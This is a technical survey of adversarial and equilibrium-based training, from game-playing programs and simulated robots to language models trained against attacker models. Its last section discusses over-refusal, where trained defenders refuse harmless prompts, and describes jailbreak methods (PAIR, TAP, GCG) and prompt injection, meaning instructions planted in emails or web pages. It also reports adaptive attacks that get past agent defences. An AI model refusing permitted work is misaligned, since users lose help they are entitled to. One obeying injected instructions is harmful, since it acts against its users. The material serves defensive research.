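DeepMind's DeepNash played Stratego using a neural version of R-NaD, without any search. According to *Stratego Master*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, it won 97.1% of 800 games against other programs and 84% of its games against human experts on the Gravon platform, where it ranked third. DeepMind (2022) said that DeepNash's play converges to a Nash equilibrium and is therefore very hard to exploit, and cited the ranking as evidence. But the convergence proof doesn't cover the neural network, and a ranking doesn't measure exploitability.

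*Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that reached a much higher level of play for a few thousand dollars. Ataraxos combines regularised policy gradients with search. A second network estimates the opponent's hidden pieces from how they have moved, and the program simulates its candidate moves on several plausible arrangements of those pieces. *Nature* published the work in September 2026, as Zewe (2026) reported in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*.

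Ataraxos played 163 million games against itself, about 34 times fewer than DeepNash, according to InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026). Training used 16 graphics processors for a week, and the second network required four more for four days. The training made large changes to the strategy early on and smaller ones later, which was meant to prevent cycling.

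Ataraxos then played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, lost one and drew four. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* notes that the program's strategy was fixed and that Niemeijer knew this, so he could look for weaknesses to use in later games. The match is therefore better evidence of how exploitable the program is than a ranking would be, although 20 games are very few for finding a weakness.

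The program for Generals.io, an online strategy game, is simpler still. Two players expand across a grid, see only the area around their own territory and try to capture each other's base. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network with PPO against its current self, with a bonus for randomness and a reward only for winning. They used no human games, no population of past opponents and no search. Training begins with the bases close together and places them further apart as the policy improves, because an untrained policy would hardly ever find a distant base.

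Training took seven days on four graphics processors. The program was first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. It beat the two highest-rated humans 189–67 and 32–18.

Straka and colleagues found that it was better to play with a running average of the network's parameters than with the latest ones:

$$\bar{\theta}_t = 0.999\,\bar{\theta}_{t-1} + 0.001\,\theta_t$$

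The parameter average covers roughly the last 1,000 updates. After the early stages of training, the averaged network was ahead in every comparison, by 65 Elo points on average. The researchers suspect that it can still handle opponents that the latest version no longer meets. If so, averaging parameters provides some of the benefit of fictitious play's average with almost no extra computation. However, it isn't the same as averaging strategies, and there is no proof that it leads to an equilibrium.

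These results show that methods related to equilibrium training can produce superhuman players cheaply. But a weak attacker beat KataGo, which was also superhuman, so an exploiter trained against a frozen copy of Ataraxos or the Generals.io program might do far better than people have. The Generals.io code is public and its simulator runs over 40 million turns per second on a single processor, so testing that program this way should be fairly affordable.

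### Exploiters in a fighting game

Ding reports such a test in *Street Fighter II*, where two identical characters fight and the policies take only the screen image as input. It compares five training methods. In independent PPO, each side trains against the other's current version. The two-timescale method does the same but has one side learn much more slowly, which guarantees convergence in theory under certain conditions. The other three are fictitious self-play, PSRO and league training.

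After training, the researchers froze the highest-rated policy for each side and trained a PPO exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. Each cell gives the figures for the left and right sides:

| Method | Training steps (millions) | Elo rating | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 46 / 46 | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two-timescale | 51 / 46 | 1,080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
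| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| League training | 647 / 630 | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |

Because the characters are the same, an unexploitable policy would limit any opponent to a win rate of about 50%, but none of the policies came close to this. A policy trained only against the game's built-in opponent lost 99% of the time on both sides, so the two-player methods helped very little.

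The ratings did not reflect how exploitable the policies were. On the left side, league training's policy was rated 600 points above independent PPO's, a gap that would normally predict a 97% win rate, yet exploiters beat the two policies 94% and 96% of the time. People could also win fairly consistently by blocking and kicking low at the right moment.

These policies were much weaker players than Ataraxos or KataGo, and the game's built-in opponent beat most of them. More training might have made them harder to exploit. All five methods also used the same PPO settings, whereas Rudolph and colleagues tuned each algorithm separately and found low exploitability with strong regularisation. The fighting-game results therefore don't rule out much better performance from a well-tuned method, but they do show that PSRO or league training can clearly improve a policy's rating and still leave it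 far from equilibrium.

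## The three approaches compared on the same problems

Robust optimisation, adversarial training and equilibrium-based training are easiest to compare in the two-site game, where each has an exact outcome. Comparisons on larger problems are harder to interpret because the methods differ in how much computation they use and in how hard people have tried to break the trained policies.

### The two-site game solved three ways

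A designer who uses robust optimisation and must choose one site to guard compares the worst cases. The designer loses at most 1 by guarding A and at most 2 by guarding B, and so chooses A.

Alternating adversarial training never converges, because the guard and the attacker keep switching sites. The worst case is 1 if the developers stop training while the guard is at A, and 2 if they stop while the guard is at B.

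Keeping all the trained defenders and picking one at random doesn't fix this. Half of them guard A, so an attacker who always goes to A does average damage of $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$. Fictitious play also averages over past policies, but it approaches 2/3 because each new policy responds to the opponent's whole history, not just its latest move.

Equilibrium-based training is meant to produce a policy that guards site A with probability two-thirds. Robust optimisation gives the same answer if the designer can choose the probability of guarding each site, rather than having to pick one site, and if the threat set includes every attack.

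| Method | Probability of guarding A | Worst-case expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Robust optimisation, one fixed site | 1 | 1 |
| Alternating training, stopped at A | 1 | 1 |
| Alternating training, stopped at B | 0 | 2 |
| Random pick from the alternating defenders | 1/2 | 1 |
| Equilibrium-based training | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Robust optimisation with randomising | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The figure of 2/3 is an average, so in any single attack the randomising defender may have the guard at B and lose 2. A defender who stays at A never loses more than 1, so someone who could survive a loss of 1 but not a loss of 2 should stay there. *Equilibrium Computation and Robust Optimization in Zero Sum Games with Submodular Structure* (2017) makes the related point that randomising suits a decision maker who acts many times and cares about the total.

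### When the approaches coincide

In robust optimisation, the learner commits first and the attacker replies. Reversing the order can change the answer. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) gives an example in which a planner minimises $x_1 + x_2$ subject to $x_1 \ge a_1$ and $x_2 \ge a_2$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are uncertain and $a_1^2 + a_2^2 \le 1$. If the planner chooses before seeing $a_1$ and $a_2$, it must set both variables to 1, for a total of 2, whereas if it chooses afterwards, it never needs a total above $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. Alternating training follows neither order, since each side keeps replying to the other's last move.

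Randomising wouldn't help the planner who chooses first, because every draw would still have to meet both requirements. It does help in an example from *Randomized Strategies for Robust Combinatorial Optimization* (2018), where the planner picks one of two items and only one will turn out to be worth 1, the other 0. Either fixed choice guarantees 0, while a coin toss guarantees 1/2 on average. In general, a learner doesn't need to randomise if it can blend its options and a blend never does worse than the average of its parts. The defender does need to randomise, because it can't place two thirds of a guard at site A.

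Even when options can't be blended, mixing them may not help. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) gives an exact condition for two classifiers. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be their error rates under attack, and let $r$ be the share of inputs on which an attacker can fool either one but not both at once. Randomising helps if

$$r > |\eta_1 - \eta_2|$$

and the best mixture is then an even coin toss, with an error rate of $(\eta_1 + \eta_2 - r)/2$. Suppose the classifiers have error rates of 40% and 50%. If $r$ is 20%, the coin toss has an error rate of 35%, which beats both. If $r$ is 6%, its error rate is 42%, and the defender should just use the better classifier.

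Adversarial training can also share its objective with the other two approaches. Meunier and colleagues prove that the usual objective, which limits how far each input can move, is exactly a distributionally robust problem. The uncertainty set contains every distribution the attacker can produce by moving inputs within the limit without changing the labels.

The same is true in robot control. Wu and colleagues note that the zero-sum game between a robot and its attacker has an equilibrium if the states and actions are finite, and that the robot's equilibrium policy is also the one with the best worst case. Whether training reaches that equilibrium depends partly on which attacks the defender remembers. In the two-site game, a defender who remembers both attacks and solves for the best worst case over them has a worst-case loss of 2/3. A defender who remembers both but minimises the average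 loss over them will always guard A, which has a worst-case loss of 1. So besides remembering old attacks, the defender needs to weight them properly and be able to randomise.

### Robots under attacks that change gradually

Liang and colleagues, who objected to simulated winds that reverse from one moment to the next, tested equilibrium-based training against the other two approaches on simulated robots. Their method is called GRAD. If $p_t$ is the attacker's change to the robot's observation or action at step $t$, they require

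$$\|p_t\| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \|p_{t+1} - p_t\| \le \bar\varepsilon$$

The first condition is the usual limit on the size of each change, and the second limits how much each change can differ from the one before. With $\bar\varepsilon = \varepsilon/5$, their usual setting, an attacker pushing as hard as possible in one direction needs ten steps to push equally hard in the other. If $\bar\varepsilon$ is $2\varepsilon$ or more, the second condition has no effect.

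GRAD applies PSRO to this game, with one population of robot policies and one of attackers. The final policy is the equilibrium mixture over the robot policies. Liang and colleagues prove that GRAD reaches an approximate equilibrium if episodes have a fixed length, the set of actions is finite and each newly trained policy is close to a best response. The proof doesn't cover the experimental results, because the robots' actions are continuous and nobody checked how close the trained policies were to best responses.

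The main rivals represent the other two approaches fairly well. PA-ATLA is the variant of alternating adversarial training whose attacker starts by picking a bad action for the robot. One version trained against the ordinary attacker and another against the gradual one. WocaR, from Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, is closer to robust optimisation. It calculates which actions an attacker could provoke in each state, then trains a second network to estimate the reward if the attacker always provoked the worst of them:

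$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{a' \in A_{\text{adv}}(s')} Q(s', a')\Big]$$

Here $A_{\text{adv}}(s')$ is the set of actions the attacker could make the agent take in the next state $s'$. WocaR needs no learned attacker. In the 2022 paper, it earned 20% more worst-case reward than PA-ATLA on the simulated robot Walker, with about half the training steps and time. The Walker trained with PA-ATLA learned to hop on one leg, which may be a sign that it overfit to its attacker.

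Liang and colleagues compared the methods on five simulated robots: Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. They trained each method with ten random seeds, reported the run with median robustness, and trained new attackers against each policy. Under gradual attacks on observations, GRAD's average reward was 45% higher than the best competing method's. When the attacker disturbed Humanoid's actions instead, GRAD's margin was 17% under ordinary attacks and 40% under gradual ones.

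The paper gives exact rewards for a variant in which the second condition applies to the average of the last ten changes:

| Simulated robot | PA-ATLA | WocaR | GRAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,334 | 2,256 | 2,869 |
| Walker2d | 2,137 | 2,619 | 3,134 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,669 | 4,228 | 4,439 |
| Ant | 2,689 | 3,229 | 3,617 |
| Humanoid | 1,573 | 2,017 | 2,736 |

GRAD outscores the better rival on every robot, by 5% to 36%. Its robustness doesn't seem to lower its scores much when there is no attack. In that setting it scored 3,482 on Hopper, 4,359 on Walker2d and 6,047 on HalfCheetah, similar to or better than the scores of policies trained to withstand changes in the physics.

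GRAD also did better than those policies on robots with altered bodies, although it had never trained on them. But its HalfCheetah score fell to 1,369 when one joint's movement was restricted, compared with 4,439 under attack. An equilibrium strategy's guarantee covers only the moves available to the attacker in the game, and restricting a joint was not one of them.

### How much of the margin comes from the equilibrium

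The methods received different amounts of training. GRAD trained for 10 million steps on the three simpler robots and 20 million on Ant and Humanoid, which took about 20 and 40 hours respectively on one graphics processor. The alternating methods trained for 2 million or 10 million steps, depending on task difficulty. GRAD may have had up to five times as much training, so some of its advantage could come from the extra training alone. Comparing GRAD with PA-ATLA trained against gradual attacks controls for the type of attack but not for the amount of training.

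Every gradual attack is a legal ordinary attack, so the best ordinary attacker must do at least as much harm as the best gradual one. Yet WocaR's reward rose when Liang and colleagues loosened the second condition, which gave the attacker more freedom. The attacker must have missed stronger attacks that were available to it, so the rewards under ordinary attacks overestimate the worst-case reward, possibly for GRAD as well. Liang and colleagues say that a smaller search space can make good attacks easier to find, which seems right.

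Andam and colleagues later retested several of the older methods with 2 million training steps each and 2,328 learned attackers per policy. Each cell gives the reward without an attack, then the lowest reward under any attack:

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadiness penalty | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
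| WocaR | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| Andam and colleagues' method | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

WocaR had the lowest worst-case reward of the six methods tested on all three robots, although on two of them it had the highest reward when there was no attack. This reverses the 2022 result on Walker. The retest may understate WocaR's performance, because it seems to have left out the original method's steadiness penalty, and a longer run might have helped. Still, WocaR, GRAD's strongest rival, may have been a good deal weaker than it looked in 2023.

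Andam and colleagues didn't test GRAD. Its results are encouraging, but they don't settle which approach is best. That would require attacking GRAD with thousands of differently tuned attackers and giving its rivals the same number of training steps. *TCRL* (2026) extends gradual attacks to robots that must also respect a safety constraint, and uses a limit on change that adapts over time.

### Training against many opponents at once

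Training against several opponents at once, in the hope that their variety covers most attacks, takes less compute than PSRO. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested this in two small zero-sum games. Their main policy trains against $n$ opponents that differ only in their random starting parameters. Training alternates between the opponents, which train against the current main policy, and the main policy, which trains against all of them. The method doesn't store old opponents or calculate an equilibrium mixture, so the defence relies on variety among the current opponents.

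In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. Czempin and Gleave trained each policy for 25 million steps, then froze it and trained new attackers against it for up to 50 million steps. Attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to beat a policy trained by plain self-play, and almost twice as many to beat one trained against 80 opponents.

In the population-based defence, every opponent trains for as long as the main policy does, so a population of 80 opponents takes 81 times as much training as self-play. The defence used about 2 billion training steps and forced the attacker to train for at most 15 million more. The attacker's training fell from up to 60% of the defender's to about 1.5%. Czempin and Gleave argue that the extra training is often tolerable, since a defender may have far more computing power than most attackers and can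 limit how often outsiders query the policy.

With longer training, attackers eventually beat the population-trained policies on average, while the average attacker against self-play got worse after about 20 million steps. This decline is better evidence of unstable attack training than of self-play's robustness, because a real attacker would keep its best version and discard the later ones.

In the second game, Simple Push, one player tries to work out from the other's movements which of two landmarks is the real target. Attackers couldn't exploit self-play policies until the researchers added a channel for sending meaningless messages. The attack worked with 50 possible messages, although an optimal player would ignore them. Training against two opponents removed most of the weakness. Attackers then needed at least as many training steps as the defender had used, and even with twice as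 many they won only slightly more than an ordinary opponent. Going from two opponents to 16 made no clear difference.

Czempin and Gleave suspect that the number of opponents needed depends on how many distinct strategies a game has. Simple Push has only a few. If they are right, the method could be practical in a large game with few sensible strategies but impractical in one like Go, where an attacker can vary a trap almost endlessly.

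### Fictitious play with continuous actions

Fictitious play needs a good best response in every round, which is hard to find when actions are continuous, such as steering angles. Many robot policies draw their actions from a bell curve around a single value. If a car can overtake on the left or the right but not through the middle, a bell curve represents its options poorly.

*DiffFP* (Karthikeyan and Pant, 2025) uses a diffusion policy instead. The policy starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an action remains, so it can favour several very different actions in the same situation. All the rival methods in the experiments also use fictitious play, so the results compare ways of learning a best response. They don't show whether fictitious play is better than adversarial training.

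In a racing simulator, a DiffFP car starting behind another car closed the gap or overtook in 12 of 20 trials and crashed once. A car trained with QSM, another method that can represent several options, succeeded in 3 and crashed in 4. With up to five unfamiliar cars on the track, DiffFP crashed in 4 of 20 trials and QSM in 11. The differences are clear, but the samples are small. Because both drivers lose from a collision, the race is a general-sum game, and the usual convergence proof for two-player zero-sum games doesn't apply.

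The advantage was less consistent in a hiding game and a chasing game. In the hiding game, DiffFP won at least 75 of 100 matches in the main role against each rival's adversaries, while the rivals won 50 to 63 against DiffFP's adversaries. In the chasing game against QSM, DiffFP won 64 of 100 matches as the evader and 32 as the chasers, so QSM won slightly more overall. The abstract reports success rates up to 30 times higher on average, but the largest ratio in the head-to-head results is four.

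In the racing task, policies trained with two standard algorithms, TD3 and SAC, appeared to converge to low exploitability, even though the TD3 cars drove in circles without making progress and the SAC cars often left the track. The exploiters may have gained little because they learned no better than the policies they were meant to exploit.

### Assumptions, guarantees and costs

In Andam and colleagues' timings on HalfCheetah, WocaR took about twice as long to train as ordinary PPO, and the two alternating methods took two to four times as long. GRAD has no directly comparable figure, but training populations usually takes more computation than training a single pair.

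| | Robust optimisation | Adversarial training | Equilibrium-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption about the adversary | Stays within a threat set fixed in advance | Uses attacks like those the search finds | Plays the modelled zero-sum game and can't see random draws |
| Guarantee | Best worst case over the set, if solved exactly | None in general beyond the attacks tested | At least the value of the game on average, if training reaches equilibrium |
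| Typical failure | Attacks outside the set, or too much caution | Cycling, or losing to a new variant of an old attack | Stopping far from equilibrium, or leaving a move out of the model |
| Cost | Low for small or rectangular problems, often intractable otherwise | A search at every update, or a second policy to train | Many best responses, or long self-play with careful tuning |

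## Language models trained against attacking models

Developers usually make a language model safer by collecting prompts that lead it to give harmful answers, then training it to respond better to them. People find new prompts, and the developers have to start again. Several research groups now train an attacking model together with the model they want to protect, which turns safety training into a game:

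1. The training program draws a request from a dataset. Some requests are harmful and others are harmless.
2. The attacker rewrites the request, trying to make harmful ones look innocent and harmless ones look suspicious.
3. The defender answers the new prompt without seeing the original request.
4. A judge, usually another language model, assesses the answer, and the program turns its verdict into rewards for both sides.
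5. Reinforcement learning updates the attacker, the defender or both.

The game needs harmless requests because a defender that only ever met harmful ones could win by refusing everything.

### Safety at equilibrium

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model to play both attacker and defender. The paper presents this method, Self-RedTeam, and includes a theorem about a simplified game in which the defender tries to get a high score and the attacker tries to lower it. An unsafe answer scores −1, and a safe answer, which can be a refusal, scores between 0 and 1. According to the theorem, if the two sides reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every prompt safely, including prompts that the attacker never sends.

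The proof is by contradiction. Let $V$ be the defender's expected score, and suppose that the equilibrium defender $\pi_D^*$ gives an unsafe answer to some prompt $x_0$. The attacker could send $x_0$ every time, and its equilibrium strategy $\pi_A^*$ must do at least as well as that. But the defender could refuse everything and score at least 0:

$$V(\pi_A^*, \pi_D^*) \;\le\; V(x_0, \pi_D^*) = -1 \;<\; 0 \;\le\; V(\pi_A^*, \text{refuse})$$

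The defender would therefore gain by switching to refusal, which can't happen at an equilibrium.

This proof assumes that the defender always gives the same answer to a given prompt. Language models normally sample their answers at random, and in that case the proof only shows that the average score on each prompt is at least 0. Suppose there are two possible prompts, one harmful and one harmless. On the harmful prompt, refusing scores 0 and helping scores −1. On the harmless prompt, a helpful answer scores 1, a refusal 0 and a dangerous answer −1. If the attacker always sends the harmful prompt and the defender always refuses it, neither can gain by changing, as long as the defender would average at least 0 on the harmless prompt. A defender that refuses everything meets this condition, and so does one that would answer the harmless prompt helpfully half the time and dangerously half the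 time.

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must give its best answer to every prompt, even one the attacker has no reason to send. In the example, the defender must then answer the harmless prompt helpfully. More generally, every answer the defender might give at this equilibrium is safe, because if an answer with a negative score had any probability, the defender could do better on that prompt by moving that probability to a refusal.

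### Testing the assumptions

Neither theorem guarantees that training will reach the equilibrium it describes, and the trained models clearly have not reached one. Liu and colleagues tested three Qwen models with PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewording a request. Training lowered PAIR's success rate from between 22% and 31% to between 11% and 19%. MAGIC trains a separate attacker and defender in turn. Against a Qwen model trained this way, PAIR succeeded 25% of the time and the strongest attack tested succeeded 55% of the time. Attacks spread over several messages succeeded even more often against both methods, although the theorems cover only a single exchange.

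*DACE* (2026) attributes the gap to attackers that settle on a few tactics and defenders that forget earlier attacks. Its method rewards the attacker for variety and mixes old attacks into the defender's training. An attacker can also be too weak to teach the defender much. Wen and colleagues found that an ordinary safety-trained model often refused to write attacks, so they first trained their attacker on worked examples. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) also trains the attacker in advance, to keep the defender from dominating.

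Shrinking gains are weak evidence of convergence, because they would also appear if the attacker had stopped finding new kinds of attack. In *CHASE* (2026), three rounds of training reduced a harmfulness score on five held-out attacks from 0.272 to 0.162 and then 0.115, which the paper interprets as a sign that the game is converging. Over the same three rounds, however, the attacker's success rate rose from 51% to 76%, although its successes became much less convincing.

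The theorems also assume a correct judge. If the judge misses some kind of harm, the defender is not penalized for causing it and the attacker is not rewarded for provoking it, so training does not correct the problem. KataGo's self-play may have failed to expose the danger to surrounded rings for a similar reason. Liu and colleagues' models also improved on tests that used other judges or fixed labels, which is evidence that the gains were not specific to one judge. Training with a newer judge further improved eight of 11 safety measures, which suggests that the original judge was limiting the results.

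The last assumption, that a safe answer is always available, is reasonable for a chatbot that can refuse, but whether refusing scores well enough depends on the rewards. In the full version of Self-RedTeam, the defender gets $+h$ for a harmless answer and $-h$ for a harmful one. It also gets $+f$ for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and $-f$ for the opposite. Refusing a harmless prompt therefore earns $h-f$, while a harmful answer to a prompt that the judge labels harmless earns $f-h$. The theorem's scoring holds only if $h$ is larger than $f$. If they are equal, a harmful answer to a well-disguised request can earn as much as a refusal.

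Additional rewards can also change the equilibria. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) gives an example in which the defender is indifferent between two responses, but adding a bonus makes "always answer" its only equilibrium strategy. The paper proves that potential-based bonuses, a standard type, leave the equilibria unchanged. Self-RedTeam adds rewards for following a format and preserving the original request's intent. Liu and colleagues interpret these as penalties for breaking the rules of a zero-sum game, which makes the guarantee approximate.

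### Zero-sum rewards and shared parameters

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) propose AdvGame. Unlike Self-RedTeam, AdvGame uses separate models for the attacker and the defender, and its game is not zero-sum.

The AdvGame paper argues that a zero-sum game makes the attacker's job too easy, because the attacker can win by getting the defender to produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, so gibberish is bad for both sides.

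The strength of this objection depends on the judge. Self-RedTeam's judge checks only whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal, so a defender that answered a harmless prompt with gibberish would probably get the full reward. These rewards also do little to encourage good writing, which may be the bigger problem. When Liu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model with the game alone, its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 37% to 21%. Adding ordinary training on good answers raised it to 38%.

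Moving away from zero-sum rewards doesn't in itself cost AdvGame the safety guarantee, since MAGIC's proof uses only the defender's rewards. But AdvGame, like the other methods, also penalises a model for drifting from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. At equilibrium, the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is then proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, AdvGame's setting, an unsafe answer worth 1 less than a refusal becomes about 22,000 times less likely relative to it, but never impossible.

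The objection to sharing parameters between attacker and defender is that the two roles give the model conflicting training signals. Paulus and colleagues add that a model able to write harmful attacks when asked is unsafe to use as a defender. Liu and colleagues address the conflict by normalising the signals separately for each role, which they found important for good results. Sharing parameters keeps the compute needed for training low, at about two to four hours on four GPUs.

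Paulus and colleagues attacked both methods with PAIR and two other standard attacks. TAP also rewords requests, while GCG uses the model's gradients to find strings that people may not be able to read. They also used AdvGame's own attacker, with ten attempts per request. Each cell gives the attack success rate for a Qwen model, then a Llama model:

| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
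|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% / 42.5% | 37.2% / 23.7% | 7.2% / 9.1% |
| TAP | 48.8% / 49.0% | 40.3% / 34.5% | 10.0% / 12.8% |
| GCG | 61.6% / 42.8% | 23.4% / 25.3% | 25.3% / 24.4% |
| AdvGame's attacker | 55.6% / 34.4% | 40.9% / 15.9% | 11.3% / 9.7% |

AdvGame is far more robust than Self-RedTeam to readable attacks, the kind AdvGame trained on, and about equally robust to GCG. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the two disputed features. AdvGame's runs could use up to 768 GPU-hours, compared with roughly 8 to 16 for Self-RedTeam. AdvGame also used a much larger judge, which compared two answers at a time instead of labelling each one separately.

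The fairest comparison with Self-RedTeam uses a version of AdvGame whose judge scores answers one at a time. PAIR succeeded 15.0% of the time against the Qwen model trained this way, still much less than the 37.2% for Self-RedTeam. This suggests that separate models, the new rewards or both help, but this version differs from Self-RedTeam in both respects and also had a larger training budget.

Results for the same defence also vary between papers. Self-RedTeam cut PAIR's success rate against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by 39% in Liu and colleagues' own tests, 28% in Wen and colleagues' and 17% in Paulus and colleagues'.

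AdvGame preserved usefulness better than Self-RedTeam on some measures. On ArenaHard, a test of answers to difficult requests, the Llama model scored 33.6 originally, 13.6 after Self-RedTeam and 41.0 after AdvGame. But both methods made the model refuse too many harmless prompts that resemble attacks. It answered 98.8% of them before training, 72.8% after Self-RedTeam and 69.9% after AdvGame. The Self-RedTeam figures for Llama may be too low, because Paulus and colleagues trained that model themselves from the public code. Liu and colleagues report that their version still answered 93.6% of such prompts.

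### How much an adapting attacker adds

All three papers also trained a defender without an adapting attacker. In AdvGame, keeping the attacker fixed raised the success rate of a set of recorded attacks from 8.5% to 16.6%. Scoring answers one at a time raised it to 30.8%, and generating the training conversations with the latest parameters instead of a running average raised it to 49.5%. So the adapting attacker helped, but the scoring method and the averaging had larger effects. Averaged parameters had also made the Generals.io program stronger.

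The same kind of attack succeeded against Self-RedTeam's 14-billion-parameter model 37% of the time after self-play and 51% of the time after training on fixed attacks. In MAGIC, by contrast, a defender trained against a frozen attacker failed on fewer attacks than one trained with the full method, 12.7% compared with 19.8%. The full method's defender was more useful, however, answering 94.5% of a set of harmless prompts compared with 81.2% for the other.

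An adapting defender also seems to keep the attacker's tactics more varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, it used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks, whereas in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI published a much larger experiment in July 2026. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker trained with about as much computation as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of its main models. The attacker specialises in prompt injection, planting instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the model do something its user didn't ask for.

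In each round, GPT-Red may change one piece of content that the defender reads. It can try drafts on the defender before choosing its final attack. GPT-Red is rewarded if a valid attack works, while the defender is rewarded for ignoring the attack and finishing its original task. These rewards usually don't add up to zero.

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses encouraged the attacker to probe each one. When an attacker trained against nine frozen models, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others.

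Wallace and colleagues also compared self-play to training against frozen attackers, using a smaller model as the defender. One frozen attacker wrote attacks when prompted, and another could test its drafts first. The defender's robustness on held-out tests rose fastest, and ended highest, when the attacker trained too. Later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones against every saved version of the defender. This is some evidence against cycling, but it doesn't rule out weaknesses that the attacker never found.

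OpenAI then included GPT-Red's attacks in the training of GPT-5.6, its latest model at the time. In a held-out exercise, GPT-Red succeeded in under 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6. After the researchers corrected one grading error, the results showed that GPT-5.6 had also resisted every attack in a set written by people. On harder held-out sets, which included GPT-Red's strongest attacks and types of task left out of training, it resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. Grading errors may account for some of the failures.

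These are large improvements, but they don't show that training reached an equilibrium. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks that GPT-Red generated. The figure of under 4% therefore measures how well GPT-5.6 resists an attacker it was trained to resist. GPT-Red could adjust its drafts during the exercise, which makes the test harder than replaying old attacks. A stricter test would freeze GPT-5.6 and train a new attacker against it. In Go, this kind of test found weaknesses in a defender that could beat every attacker it had trained with.

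### Attackers who adapt after release

Attackers can also adapt to a model after its release. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested published defences against attackers who knew exactly how each one worked. These attackers raised the attack success rate above 90% for many of the defences, according to *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026).

Ma and colleagues note that such attacks often needed human help and were therefore hard to reproduce. Their own automated attacker is much weaker. It doesn't know which defence it faces and learns only how often each attempt succeeds. A language model studies the results so far and writes a new attack, for six rounds in total. Even so, it greatly increased the success rate against several defences for an agent built on GPT-4o-mini:

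| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters what the agent reads | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Filters what the agent reads | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Filters what the agent reads | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Restricts what the agent does | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard blocked the fixed attack every time but let through more than a quarter of the adaptive ones. None of the ten defences in the study is a model trained in an attacker–defender game, so these results don't show that GPT-5.6 would fail similarly. Adaptive attacks could still beat models trained this way, since nobody has shown that any of them is at an equilibrium.

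### Restricting what the agent may do

Developers can also reduce losses by changing the game. In the two-site game, the defender can't guarantee an average loss below 2/3, however well it trains. But if it can wall off site A, the guard can stay at B and the loss falls to zero. Restricting an agent's actions works similarly, because a successful deception does less damage if the agent can't carry out the harmful action.

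Progent limits the agent to the tools needed for the user's request. CaMeL and ROPE track where information comes from, so that text on an untrusted web page can't determine who receives a payment. If their rules are correct, an attacker gains nothing by rewording an instruction. DRIFT is less secure against rewording because it relies partly on a language model's judgement while the agent is running. Ma and colleagues' attacker more than doubled DRIFT's failure rate on each of the three main models tested.

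These defenses can also block legitimate work. With no attack under way, DRIFT reduced the share of tasks that an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 completed from 70% to 46%. CaMeL gave the best protection overall but reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. Progent and ROPE reduced it by at most seven percentage points. The comparison shares some authors with ROPE, so an independent test would be useful. The filters PIGuard and ProtectAI also cut task completion, by a quarter to a half.

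Restrictions work best when the user says exactly what the agent should do. If the user asks the agent to do everything on an online to-do list, a planted instruction can look like another item. On tasks of this kind, the adaptive attacker succeeded about half the time against the three filters in the table. It succeeded at most 11% of the time against Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, partly because Progent and DRIFT only let the agent read information on many of these tasks. This restriction can also stop the agent from doing what the user wanted.

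This approach also does little when the answer itself is harmful, as with the harmful requests used to train Self-RedTeam, MAGIC and AdvGame. A chatbot needs no tools to write a dangerous answer, so its safety still depends on its training and on any filters around it.
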